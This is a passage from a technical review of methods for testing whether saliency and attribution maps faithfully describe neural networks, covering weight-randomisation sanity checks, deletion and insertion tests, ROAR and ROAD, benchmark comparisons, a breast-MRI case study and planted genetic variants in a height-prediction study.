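For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7. They trained a network on the shuffled data until it got more than 95% of the training labels right. They then compared its maps for test images with those of a normally trained network.

The shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising them. This is an extreme case of overfitting, and the network's accuracy on test images is no better than chance, or about 10% for ten digits.

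The plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, many scores changed sign but the digit was still easy to see. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Someone looking at these maps could easily think the network could recognize digits.

The digit-shaped maps may even be faithful. To memorise the images, the network has to tell them apart by their strokes, because the background is black in all of them. A map that highlights the digit is therefore not evidence that the network has learned to recognise digits. Test accuracy reveals this kind of overfitting even when the map does not.

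### Why untrained networks highlight edges

Adebayo and colleagues explain the edges with a very small network, which applies one filter across the image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. A one-dimensional version shows how it works. Suppose each unit computes 3 times the pixel on its right minus 2 times the pixel on its left, and the image contains an edge:

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
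| Pixel value | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 1 | 3 | 3 | −2 | −2 | 1 |

Away from the edge, every unit is active, so each pixel's derivative is 3 − 2 = 1. At the edge, two units compute 3 × 1 − 2 × 5 = −7, which their ReLUs set to zero. This changes the derivatives of the four nearest pixels, so the map marks the edge even though the weights 3 and −2 are arbitrary.

This map is the network's true gradient, so even an untrained network can have a faithful map that outlines the objects in a picture. A trained network of the same design may share some of those outlines.

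Another problem with guided backpropagation is that it partly reconstructs the input image under certain conditions, including random weights, according to an analysis by Nie and colleagues that Adebayo and colleagues cite.

### The effect of multiplying by the input

With a black baseline, the multiplier in Integrated Gradients is the image itself, which stays the same whatever happens to the weights.

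Suppose a fifth of an image's pixels are 1 and the rest are 0, and we multiply the image by two unrelated sets of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The correlation between the two products is 0 on average, but the correlation between their absolute values is about 0.58, because both products are zero wherever the image is zero. Taking absolute values can therefore make Integrated Gradients appear not to depend on the weights, even when its signed scores have changed completely.

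Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested Integrated Gradients with and without the multiplier in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*. On an Inception network, the maps without the multiplier looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original maps was about half that of the maps with the multiplier. When a network was trained on shuffled digit labels, the maps with the multiplier still showed the digit, while those without it showed almost nothing of the digit.

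Kokhlikyan and colleagues got a different result with text. They trained BERT, a language model, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and then randomised its layers. With or without the multiplier, the typical similarity between the maps before and after randomisation was close to zero. Shuffling the training labels also changed the maps. They point out that a token's score is a sum over all the numbers in its embedding. Positive and negative terms cancel in this sum, and embeddings have no visible outlines like those in a photograph.

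They conclude that maps are more sensitive to randomisation for text than for images. However, their main comparison used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. When they calculated rank correlations for both, the typical value fell to about zero for each. The choice of measure may therefore explain part of the difference.

Comparing maps with and without the input multiplier is a good way to see how much of the visible structure comes from the image. But it isn't a reason to drop the multiplier for good, because without it the scores no longer add up to the change in output, and they measure average sensitivity instead of contribution.

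### Noise improves the score

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) accept that a map should respond to the network's weights, but they object to the common practice of ranking methods by how much their maps change when those weights are randomized.

One reason is that noise lowers the similarity between any two maps. For two patches with the same mean, SSIM is

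(2 × covariance + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C)

where C is a small constant. Suppose that both variances are 1, the covariance is 0.5 and C is 0.01. The SSIM is then 1.01/2.01, or 0.50. If we add independent noise with a variance of 3 to each patch, the covariance stays the same but the SSIM falls to 1.01/8.01, or 0.13. The method now seems much more sensitive to the weights, although only the noise has changed.

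Binder and colleagues prove that if the covariance can't be negative, a map with zero covariance minimises the expected SSIM. A method that ignored the network and output new random numbers each time would therefore score very well. Plain gradients are noisy in deep ReLU networks, which gives them an advantage in this test that is unrelated to faithfulness.

### Why a faithful map may change little

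The other reason is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above them can't respond to it, whatever their weights. A faithful map should therefore give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues randomised every layer above the twelfth in VGG-16, an image classifier. LRP maps still highlighted faces, hats and the outline of a fish, and gave little weight to grass and the surface of a lake.

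Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose a unit receives two equally large groups of signals, and every signal in the first group is at least ten times as strong as any in the second. If the weights are random and the first group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the second group contributes more is at most about 3%. This follows from a theorem that Binder and colleagues prove for single units. The limit rises to 25% when there are a hundred times as many weak signals as strong ones.

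Many networks also have skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer and add it back afterwards. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, which has skip connections, the network's logits remained strongly related to their earlier values, and the LRP map barely changed. A faithful map should behave this way, because the network's behaviour had barely changed.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) offers a different explanation, that the task itself can make the maps similar. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit. Similar maps would then be correct for both networks.

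They designed tasks in which the maps from a trained and an untrained network should differ. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. After training, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso. With an untrained network, both methods highlighted both photographs. Guided backpropagation also passed the test on two tasks made from digits.

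Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye from a few examples, but those are enough to show that guided backpropagation doesn't always ignore the weights. The earlier example ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) also shows this, because swapping its two weights changes its guided backpropagation map from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The method is still unfaithful, but it failed the original test partly because of the choice of images and networks.

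### Revised tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to correct these problems. First, they randomised from the bottom layer upwards, as Binder and colleagues had suggested. On ImageNet, randomising a single layer at either end reduced accuracy to chance, but the maps changed more when randomisation started at the bottom. Maps from guided backpropagation and one form of LRP, which had seemed almost unaffected by randomisation from the top, now changed clearly. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

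The "smooth" test reduces noise in the maps before comparing them, by averaging each map over 50 noisy copies of the image for both the original and the randomised network. This made the gradient methods look less sensitive to the weights and hardly affected guided backpropagation. However, the largest SSIM gap between methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Either noise explains only a small part of the gap, or the averaging leaves much of the noise in place.

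Their "efficient" test doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's scores into 100 bins and calculates the entropy, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the bins:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ × log(pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. The result is the relative increase in entropy after randomising the whole network. If it rises from 2 to 3, the result is 0.5. Random noise has about the same entropy each time, so it should score close to 0.

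This removes the reward for noise but introduces another weakness, because the entropy doesn't depend on where the scores are. If randomising the network moved every high score from the bird to the sky, the entropy would stay the same and the result would be 0, even though the map had changed completely.

Hedström and colleagues compared ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and no method was consistently best. Guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients in the efficient test, the reverse of the original finding. Random noise, included as a control, ranked lower than in the original test, as it should, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a form of LRP ranked below it.

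To compare the tests, they checked whether each gave steady results under small disturbances to the inputs or weights and different results under large ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test's 16 published scores average 0.61, compared with 0.62 for the smooth test and 0.65 for the efficient one. Each new test scored higher than the original in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The improvement is modest, and many of the differences are within the reported variation.

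### Recent uses, including transformers

The result still depends on the measure used to compare maps. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and compared maps from a variant of LRP. SSIM fell to between 0.45 and 0.56, but the other measures showed hardly any change. The objections of Binder and colleagues also apply most strongly to these layers, because randomising them leaves all the lower layers intact.

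The test's result can also depend on which layer is shuffled. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tested a masking method by shuffling the weights of one layer at a time. The rank correlation with the original map was about 0.1 for three layers and 0.92 for the fourth.

Researchers now also run the test on vision transformers, sometimes without measuring how much the maps change. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomised attention layers in a small transformer and used only pictures to show that the maps had deteriorated.

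*qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows why one number isn't enough either. It compared attribution maps from before and after randomising a vision transformer. Integrated Gradients changed the most, with a cosine similarity of 0.628. A map built into the network changed little by that measure (0.963), but its patch rankings before and after were negatively correlated, and the top 10% of patches overlapped by only 10.9%, about what chance would give.

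Cosine similarity is misleading here because it is high for smooth maps with no negative scores, even when they are unrelated. For example, two unrelated maps whose scores are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.997. For such maps, rank correlation or the overlap between their highest-scoring regions is more informative.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea to other ways of explaining networks. The title refers to a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions because they hadn't corrected for the number of comparisons. Similarly, a simple classifier could predict the sentiment of film reviews with some success from the activations of an untrained BERT. The paper proposes comparing any finding with the same analysis of a randomised network.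 It also suggests using partly trained networks or randomising only one block, since each comparison tests something different.

### What a failure or a pass justifies

Failing such a test counts against using a method for tasks that depend on the information it ignores. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If its maps are the same as those of a network trained on the real diagnoses, the method can't explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses. The method might still be useful for outlining objects in a picture.

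Before rejecting a method, the user should check that the network really changed and that a correct map would have changed with it. Randomising every layer avoids most of the problems that Binder and colleagues describe. Keeping the signs of the scores, when the method gives them meaning, avoids the false alarm with Integrated Gradients. A failure is much stronger evidence against the method on a task like the paired photographs, where trained and untrained networks should respond to different regions.

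We can conclude less from a pass than from a failure. Suppose we take a correct gradient map and move every score to another pixel, using the same rearrangement each time. The new map depends on the weights as much as the old one did, so it passes both tests, but it highlights the wrong places. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) therefore concludes too much when it treats low similarity between maps before and after randomisation as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

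Sarpong and Commey likewise call the tests necessary but not sufficient. Cedro and Chlebus found that pretraining made maps depend more on the learned weights but did not consistently make them better at locating the object or disease. Hedström and colleagues found that the maps from all ten methods they tested changed at least somewhat under randomisation, so passing the test also does little to help a user choose among methods.

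## Testing a map by removing what it highlights

A gradient map with every score moved to the wrong pixel can still pass the weight-randomisation test. Removing the pixels it highlights should expose the error, because the network's output will hardly change. Most tests of faithfulness rely on this idea. But removing a pixel from an image means replacing it with something else, and the result can depend on the replacement.

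### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test has five steps:

1. Rank the pixels, or small patches of them, by their scores in the map.
2. Replace the highest-ranked ones with a neutral value, such as the average colour of the dataset.
3. Run the network on the altered image and record its probability for the class that the map explains.
4. Replace the next highest-ranked ones as well, and continue to the end of the ranking.
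5. Average the recorded probabilities, which gives the area under the deletion curve.

If the map is good, the probability falls early and the average is low. The insertion test instead starts from a blank image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a good map gives a high average.

Suppose an image has four patches. The network gives the class a probability of 0.1 when the image is blank, and patches A, B, C and D add 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 to that probability.

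| Ranking | Probability after each deletion | Deletion score | Probability after each insertion | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Random, on average | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.6 |
| D, C, B, A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.4 |

We need the random ranking to interpret the other scores. A deletion score of 0.2 is good here because random removal gives 0.4. If covering any patch made the network's output drop sharply, even a useless map could score 0.2.

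The two tests agree in this example because the patches' effects add up, but they can disagree when inputs are redundant. For example, max(x₁, x₂) equals 1 at (1, 1), and setting either input to zero leaves it at 1. If we add a third input that has no effect, the deletion score is ⅔ for both the ranking x₁, x₃, x₂ and the ranking x₃, x₁, x₂, so it doesn't distinguish a map that puts a useful input first from one that puts the useless input first. The insertion score does, because it is 1 for the first ranking and ⅔ for the second. With min(x₁, x₂), only deletion separates the two rankings, because restoring x₁ or x₂ alone leaves the output at 0.

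### Inputs the network has never seen

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. But when they trained new networks on pictures altered in the same way, accuracy reached 63.5%. The altered pictures therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the original network failed largely because it had never seen pictures like these.

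A steep deletion curve can therefore mean that the map found the important pixels, or that the gaps themselves disrupted the network's prediction. Comparing the curve with one from a random ranking helps, but it doesn't rule out the second explanation, because different maps leave gaps of different shapes and some shapes may disrupt the prediction more than others.

The shape of the gaps depends partly on how detailed the map is. *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Vandersmissen and Oramas, 2024) compared eight methods on ImageNet. Integrated Gradients, which gives finely speckled maps, had the best deletion score (0.059) but one of the worst insertion scores (0.50). Grad-CAM, which gives broad blobs, did much worse on deletion (0.169) but better on insertion (0.616). Blurring the Integrated Gradients maps improved their insertion score to 0.55 but worsened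 their deletion score to 0.134.

Deletion tends to favour fine maps and insertion coarse ones, whether or not the maps describe the network correctly. Greying out a few scattered pixels can be enough to disrupt a network's prediction, but a few scattered pixels on a blank background rarely form a recognisable image.

### Confidence

Nourelahi and colleagues found that deletion and insertion scores also depend on the network's confidence on the original image. Suppose one network starts the deletion test at a probability of 0.56 and another at 0.89, and both curves fall to zero in a straight line. The areas under the curves are 0.28 and 0.445, so the less confident network seems to have the better map, although both lose confidence at the same relative rate. On the insertion test, it would seem to have the worse map.

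This matters a lot when comparing networks, especially ordinary and adversarially trained ones, which often differ in confidence. It has little effect when comparing several maps of the same prediction, because they all start from the same confidence.

One remedy is to divide the fall in confidence by the starting confidence. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks that label every pixel of an image. In the example, each network then loses the same share of its confidence at every step. But grey pixels may disrupt one network more than another, and the division doesn't correct for this, so each network also needs its own random ranking.

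### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain") to deal with the unfamiliar inputs that removing pixels creates. They ranked the pixels of every training and test image by the map's values, replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trained a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the map ranks the useful pixels highest, the new network should predict badly. They repeated each training run five times and included two controls that don't depend on the network: a random ranking and an edge filter.

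This table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks on photographs of birds and food with 90% of the pixels removed. Lower accuracy means the map was better at identifying pixels useful for classification.

| Ranking | Birds | Food |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Random | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge filter | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Plain gradient | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.3% | 80.9% |
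| SmoothGrad | 65.0% | 83.1% |
| SmoothGrad, gradients squared before averaging | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| VarGrad | 9.2% | 15.7% |

Removing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest hardly affected accuracy, while removing pixels at random reduced it far more. But squaring the gradients before averaging them, or using their variance across the noisy copies of the image (VarGrad), ranked pixels much better than chance.

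The sign of the scores explains a little of this. Hooker and colleagues ranked the signed scores, so a pixel with a large negative gradient counted as one of the least important. When they squared the scores of the plain methods, which ranks pixels the same way as taking absolute values, those methods did slightly better than the random ranking but still much worse than VarGrad.

### The shape of what is removed

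*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives one reason why a good map can score worse than a random ranking. In its example, a network has to classify whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A correct map marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a grey hole on that side. The retrained network can then infer the answer from the position of the hole. Its accuracy stays high, so the map scores poorly on the test.

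On CIFAR-10, the positions of the removed pixels can reveal much about an image's class. A network trained only on masks showing which pixels to remove reached almost 80% accuracy when the masks came from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, compared with 85% for a network trained on full images. A random mask contains no information about the class, which gives the random ranking an advantage in ROAR.

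The shape of the holes can also improve a map's score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two random controls on photographs of birds. Retrained networks were 71.0% accurate when half of the pixels were missing at random, but 28.2% accurate when the missing half was a single random rectangle. With 90% missing, the figures were 62.0% and 5.3%. Neighbouring pixels are so alike that a network can use them to fill in scattered gaps, but it can't recover what was in a large hole.

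If so, blurring a map should improve its ROAR score. Song and colleagues tested this on three datasets with nine kinds of map and three removal levels. In 76 of the 81 comparisons, blurring lowered the retrained network's accuracy, which means a better score. However, blurring a finished map can't add any information about the network.

Hooker and colleagues noticed that squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad removed whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. These two methods may therefore have succeeded partly because of the shape of what they removed. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues later found no substantial gain in faithfulness from adding SmoothGrad or VarGrad to other methods.

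### Does ROAR test the network or the data?

Suppose two inputs each give away the answer, and a network uses only the first. A perfect map ranks that input at the top. ROAR removes it and retrains the network, which learns to use the other input and is just as accurate, so the perfect map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until a whole set of redundant inputs is gone, so they test several removal levels. In this example, removing both inputs would show that the pair contains the answer, but not which of the two the original network used.

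Their own demonstration raises the same issue. They made a dataset with 16 inputs, all affected by a shared nuisance, and put the signal in only four. They then ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the twelve uninformative ones first, and removed them in that order. A linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining. With retraining, it stayed the same until they began removing the informative inputs. They conclude that the test without retraining gave the wrong answer.

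ROAR correctly showed where the information is in the data, but the simpler test gave a more accurate picture of what the model depended on. The original model can use the twelve uninformative inputs to estimate the nuisance and subtract it, just as x₁ − x₂ uses x₂. Removing them therefore damages that model, and a faithful map should give them high scores. Retraining hides the damage because the new model can cancel the nuisance using the four informative inputs alone.

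For this reason, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) left ROAR out of their comparison in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*. ROAR is more useful to a biologist who wants to know which inputs carry information than to an auditor who wants to know which ones a particular network uses.

### Filling the gaps more naturally

ROAD ("remove and debias"), Rong and colleagues' alternative to ROAR, keeps the original network and makes the removed pixels harder to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving each of the four direct neighbours a weight of 1/6 and each of the four diagonal ones 1/12. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves for all their values together. It then adds a little random noise so that the network can't learn to recognise the averages.

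ROAD was tested with eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10. A good test should rank the methods roughly the same whether it removes the most important pixels first or the least important ones. When the removed pixels were replaced with a fixed colour, the correlation between the two rankings was about zero. For example, the smoothed version of Integrated Gradients was the worst of four related methods under one removal order and the best under the other. When the removed pixels were replaced with averages of their neighbours, the correlation rose to about 0.6.

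Retraining also became less important. When they removed the most important pixels first, the correlation between rankings with and without retraining was 0.15 with a fixed colour and 0.84 with the averages. So they recommend skipping retraining, which cuts the time for one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

ROAD doesn't remove the advantage of coarse maps, though. Song and colleagues found that blurring the maps improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons, and Vandersmissen and Oramas found that it improved SmoothGrad's score from 0.447 to 0.185 (lower is better). Part of the reason is probably that ROAD replaces each removed pixel with an average of its neighbours, which is usually close to the pixel's own value. Removing scattered pixels therefore changes almost nothing, and much information is lost only when the removed pixels form a large hole.

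### DiffROAR

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli change ROAR to compare the pixels a map ranks highest with those it ranks lowest. They train one network on images that keep only the top k% of pixels and another on images that keep only the bottom k%. The DiffROAR score is the first network's accuracy minus the second's. If the top 10% of pixels give 60% accuracy and the bottom 10% give 70%, the score is −10 points. A random ranking scores zero on average.

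They ranked pixels by the absolute value of the plain gradient. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever they kept less than 40% of the pixels, which means the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful for classifying the images than those with the smallest. A simpler kind of ordinary network had positive scores on photographs of house numbers and was about level with a random ranking on pictures of clothing.

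Adversarially trained networks had clearly positive scores on all four datasets, and training against larger alterations raised the scores further. This agrees with the finding that these networks' gradients fall more often on the object. But DiffROAR also involves retraining, so a negative score shows that large gradients don't mark the most informative pixels. It doesn't show that the gradients describe the network incorrectly.

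Shah and colleagues built a dataset called BlockMNIST so that they would know where the information in each image was. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both the digit and the square pattern, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. When the digit was always at the top, the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted only the digit too.

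Shah and colleagues use the term feature leakage for this effect, in which the gradient for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images. They prove that it can occur in a simplified setting, using a very wide network with one hidden layer. If the signal can appear in any of five blocks, the gradient for an image is equally large in all five, regardless of which one contains the signal in that image, and is zero in the blocks where the signal never appears.

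A smaller example shows how this happens. Suppose that the signal, +1 or −1, is in either x₁ or x₂ and the other input is 0. The model x₁ + x₂ is always right, and its gradient is (1, 1) for every image. For the image (1, 0), the gradient correctly measures sensitivity, because changing x₂ would change the output, but not contribution, because x₂ adds nothing to the output. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the correct contributions, (1, 0). This might not work in BlockMNIST, because the uninformative block there isn't blank.

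### How far the tests agree

Klein and colleagues' benchmark, LATEC, compares 17 attribution methods using 20 measures, 11 of which are meant to measure faithfulness. For each method, they tested whether these 11 measures agreed on its rank significantly better than random ranks would. For images, the measures did so in only 44% of cases on average. The figure was 100% for expected gradients, 33% for Integrated Gradients and 0% for occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn. With only 11 measures, the test could miss some real agreement, but individual ranks also differ greatly between measures. Integrated Gradients came first of the 17 on deletion and twelfth on ROAD, while Grad-CAM came twelfth and fourth, as one would expect if deletion favours fine maps and ROAD favours coarse ones.

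They recommend expected gradients as a first choice because it ranked well on faithfulness and stability, with an average faithfulness rank of 5.9 for images. Averaging over many measures reduces the effect of one odd result, but it doesn't correct a flaw that most of the measures share, such as relying on inputs unfamiliar to the network.

Gevaert and colleagues ran a similar comparison on eight image datasets and also found low correlations between most measures. Even on a single measure, the ranking of the methods often changed from one image to the next. The best method could also depend on the dataset. DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over several baselines, scored better than plain DeepLIFT on 60–80% of ImageNet images by most measures, but worse on most images of handwritten digits. Gevaert and colleagues conclude that users should test methods on their own data.

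Klein and colleagues, by contrast, found that rankings usually carry over from one image dataset to another. The choice of datasets may explain the difference. Gevaert and colleagues included images of 28 × 28 pixels as well as large photographs, and their results were more alike across the three collections of large photographs.

Correlations between measures can mislead when they compare scores across images rather than across methods. Vandersmissen and Oramas calculated such correlations between insertion and deletion, after reversing one scale so that higher was better on both. They found strong negative correlations, from −0.64 to −0.72, which they interpret as evidence that the tests reward opposite qualities in a map. The network's confidence could also produce this result. When the network assigns a high probability to the full image, the area under both curves tends to be larger.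 A larger area means a better insertion score but a worse deletion score, even if the maps are equally good.

Both studies found that scores with different replacement values were usually well correlated across images. Even when the correlation is high, the choice of replacement value could still change the ranking of the methods.

### A case from breast MRI

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* how much such choices can matter. They used 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts, each labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. Their network, a transformer that reads a scan as a series of slices, classified 57% of the 116 test scans correctly. It was best at recognising malignant cases, with an AUROC of 0.81.

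The deletion test removed patches in steps of 5% of the image, using four different methods. Three methods replaced each patch with a fixed brightness, either "black", "white" or the lowest value in the scan. Black was ten standard deviations below the average and white was ten above, both outside the range of the test scans. The fourth method, attention masking, left the image unchanged but stopped the transformer from using the patch.

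The table gives deletion scores for maps of a particular class. Gradient attention rollout, Grad-SAM and GMAR combine a transformer's attention weights with gradients in different ways.

| Method | Black | Lowest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
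| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method is about as good as a random ranking, and HiResCAM is slightly worse. This is probably because black patches are so far outside the normal range that they disrupt the network wherever they are, so the order of removal hardly matters. Someone who used only black patches would conclude that none of the maps was faithful, but with attention masking, all of the methods are clearly better than random.

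Poolpol and colleagues also stress, correctly, that the best method changes with the replacement, but the evidence for this is weaker. Gradient attention rollout and Grad-CAM never differ by more than 0.01, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap in every column. The order of the weaker methods is also uncertain, because GMAR scores 0.412 with attention masking in one of the study's tables and 0.445 in another, and HiResCAM's score of 0.417 lies between them.

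The result also depends on which part of the curve is scored. With attention masking, the two leading methods tied on the full deletion curve, but gradient attention rollout was slightly ahead over the first 30% of removals (0.110 against 0.117). Grad-CAM was slightly ahead on insertion (0.637 against 0.621).

The choice of class made a larger difference. Plain attention maps are the same for every class, while Grad-CAM makes a separate map for each. To compare them on equal terms, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient method's maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random ranking's 0.512. The last layer's attention weights scored 0.407, which was better than the averaged Grad-CAM maps but worse than the class-specific ones. The loss of class information may not explain the whole change, because the averaged maps also used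 absolute gradients.

Some researchers prefer attention masking because it removes the patch completely and separates the attribution methods more clearly. The first reason is good, although a network may also behave oddly when patches are missing. The second is weaker, since a test can separate methods clearly and still rank them wrongly. Convolutional networks have no attention to mask, so their users still have to choose what to put in place of the removed pixels.

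Looking at the maps would not have revealed these results. In the study's example of a malignant scan, every class-specific method highlighted the lesion, even though their scores differed widely.

### A protocol

The person running the test can influence the result through each of these choices, so it is best to make them before seeing any scores:

1. Choose the class, and use it for both the map and the curve. The predicted class is usually the right one for explaining a decision. For the MRI network, it differed from the true class in 43% of test scans.
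2. Choose a patch size that suits the claim. Single pixels are too small for a claim about a lesion, and large patches can't test a claim about its edge.
3. Choose a main replacement that stays within the normal range of the data, and at least two others. Report the results for all of them.
4. Decide how much of the image to remove. Gevaert and colleagues stop at 15%, because images become less realistic as more pixels go.
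5. Discard methods that fail a fair weight-randomisation test.
6. Run deletion and insertion on the same images, with a random ranking of patches of the same size as a control. Add an edge filter and a blurred copy of each map.
7. Compare each map with the controls image by image, and report the uncertainty and the share of images on which it wins.
8. When comparing networks, divide by the starting confidence and give each network its own random ranking.

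A further control is to rank the patches using the same method's map of a different image. This keeps the typical shape of the method's maps but puts the scores in the wrong places. If the other image's map does as well as the correct one, the method's good test result comes from the shape of its maps or from something that all the images share, such as an object in the centre.

If two methods swap ranks when the replacement changes, the test hasn't shown that either is more faithful. A method that beats every control with every replacement has much better support, even if its exact rank is uncertain.

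## Testing a map against a known answer

Deletion tests are needed because nobody knows in advance what a network trained on real data depends on. Another approach is to build a test case with a known answer and check whether the map matches it. Researchers have done this by planting motifs in artificial DNA and by placing a digit in one of two blocks of an image.

Planting a feature in the data doesn't ensure that a network uses it. If a researcher plants two marks and the network learns only one, a perfect map will highlight only that one and will be counted as half wrong when scored against both.

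To find out whether the network uses the planted cue, the researcher has to change the cue and see whether the output changes. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues measure this with a "spurious score" in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They take images that lack the cue and aren't assigned to the cue's class by the network, then add the cue. The score is the share of these images that the network now assigns to that class. If adding a hospital tag to 200 hand X-rays changes 180 of the predictions to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9.

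A network counts as relying on a cue if its score for that cue is above 0.85, and as normal if its score is below 0.1 for every cue. The upper limit is convincing, but the lower one is less so, because a tag could raise the probability of a class from 10% to 40% without ever making it the top prediction, and the score would still be zero.

### Planted variants in a study of height

Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, planted known answers among real human genomes. They trained networks on data from the UK Biobank, a British medical database, to predict height, adjusted for age and sex, from more than half a million genetic variants in about 300,000 people. A variant is a place in the genome where people differ. For each variant, the network receives the number of copies of the rarer version that a person carries (0, 1 or 2).

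They added 400 artificial variants, 100 of each of these kinds:

- additive, where each copy goes with about the same difference in height
- dominant, where one copy goes with the same difference as two
- recessive, where only people with two copies differ
- epistatic, which come in 50 pairs, where neither variant is related to height by itself but the combination is

To make an additive variant, they started from people's actual heights and added noise:

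z = ρy + √(1 − ρ²) × e

Here y is the standardised height, e is random noise, and ρ is the intended correlation, between 0.018 and 0.070. The variable z is then cut into the values 0, 1 and 2. The strongest planted variant accounts for only about 0.5% of the variation in height.

Reynolds and Pan ranked all variants by their average absolute score over about 33,000 test participants. Recall is the share of planted variants that reach the top of this ranking. For the top 1% (5,530 variants), a random ranking would have a recall of about 0.01.

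To measure precision, they trained another network in which every real variant had a decoy. A decoy is a copy of real genetic data shuffled among the participants, so it is unrelated to their height. If useless real variants reach the top of the ranking as often as decoys do, then

precision = 1 − (decoys in the top group / real variants in the top group)

A precision of 0.92 in the top 1% means that those 11,703 variants include roughly 900 decoys and 10,800 real variants.

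To measure stability, they trained ten more networks from different random starts. For each variant, they divided the standard deviation of its score across the networks by the mean, then took the median over all variants. The combined score is the geometric mean of recall, precision and a stability score that falls as this variation rises. All recall and precision figures below are for the top 1%.

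| Method | Additive recall | Dominant recall | Recessive recall | Epistatic recall | Precision | Variation between networks | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| with SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
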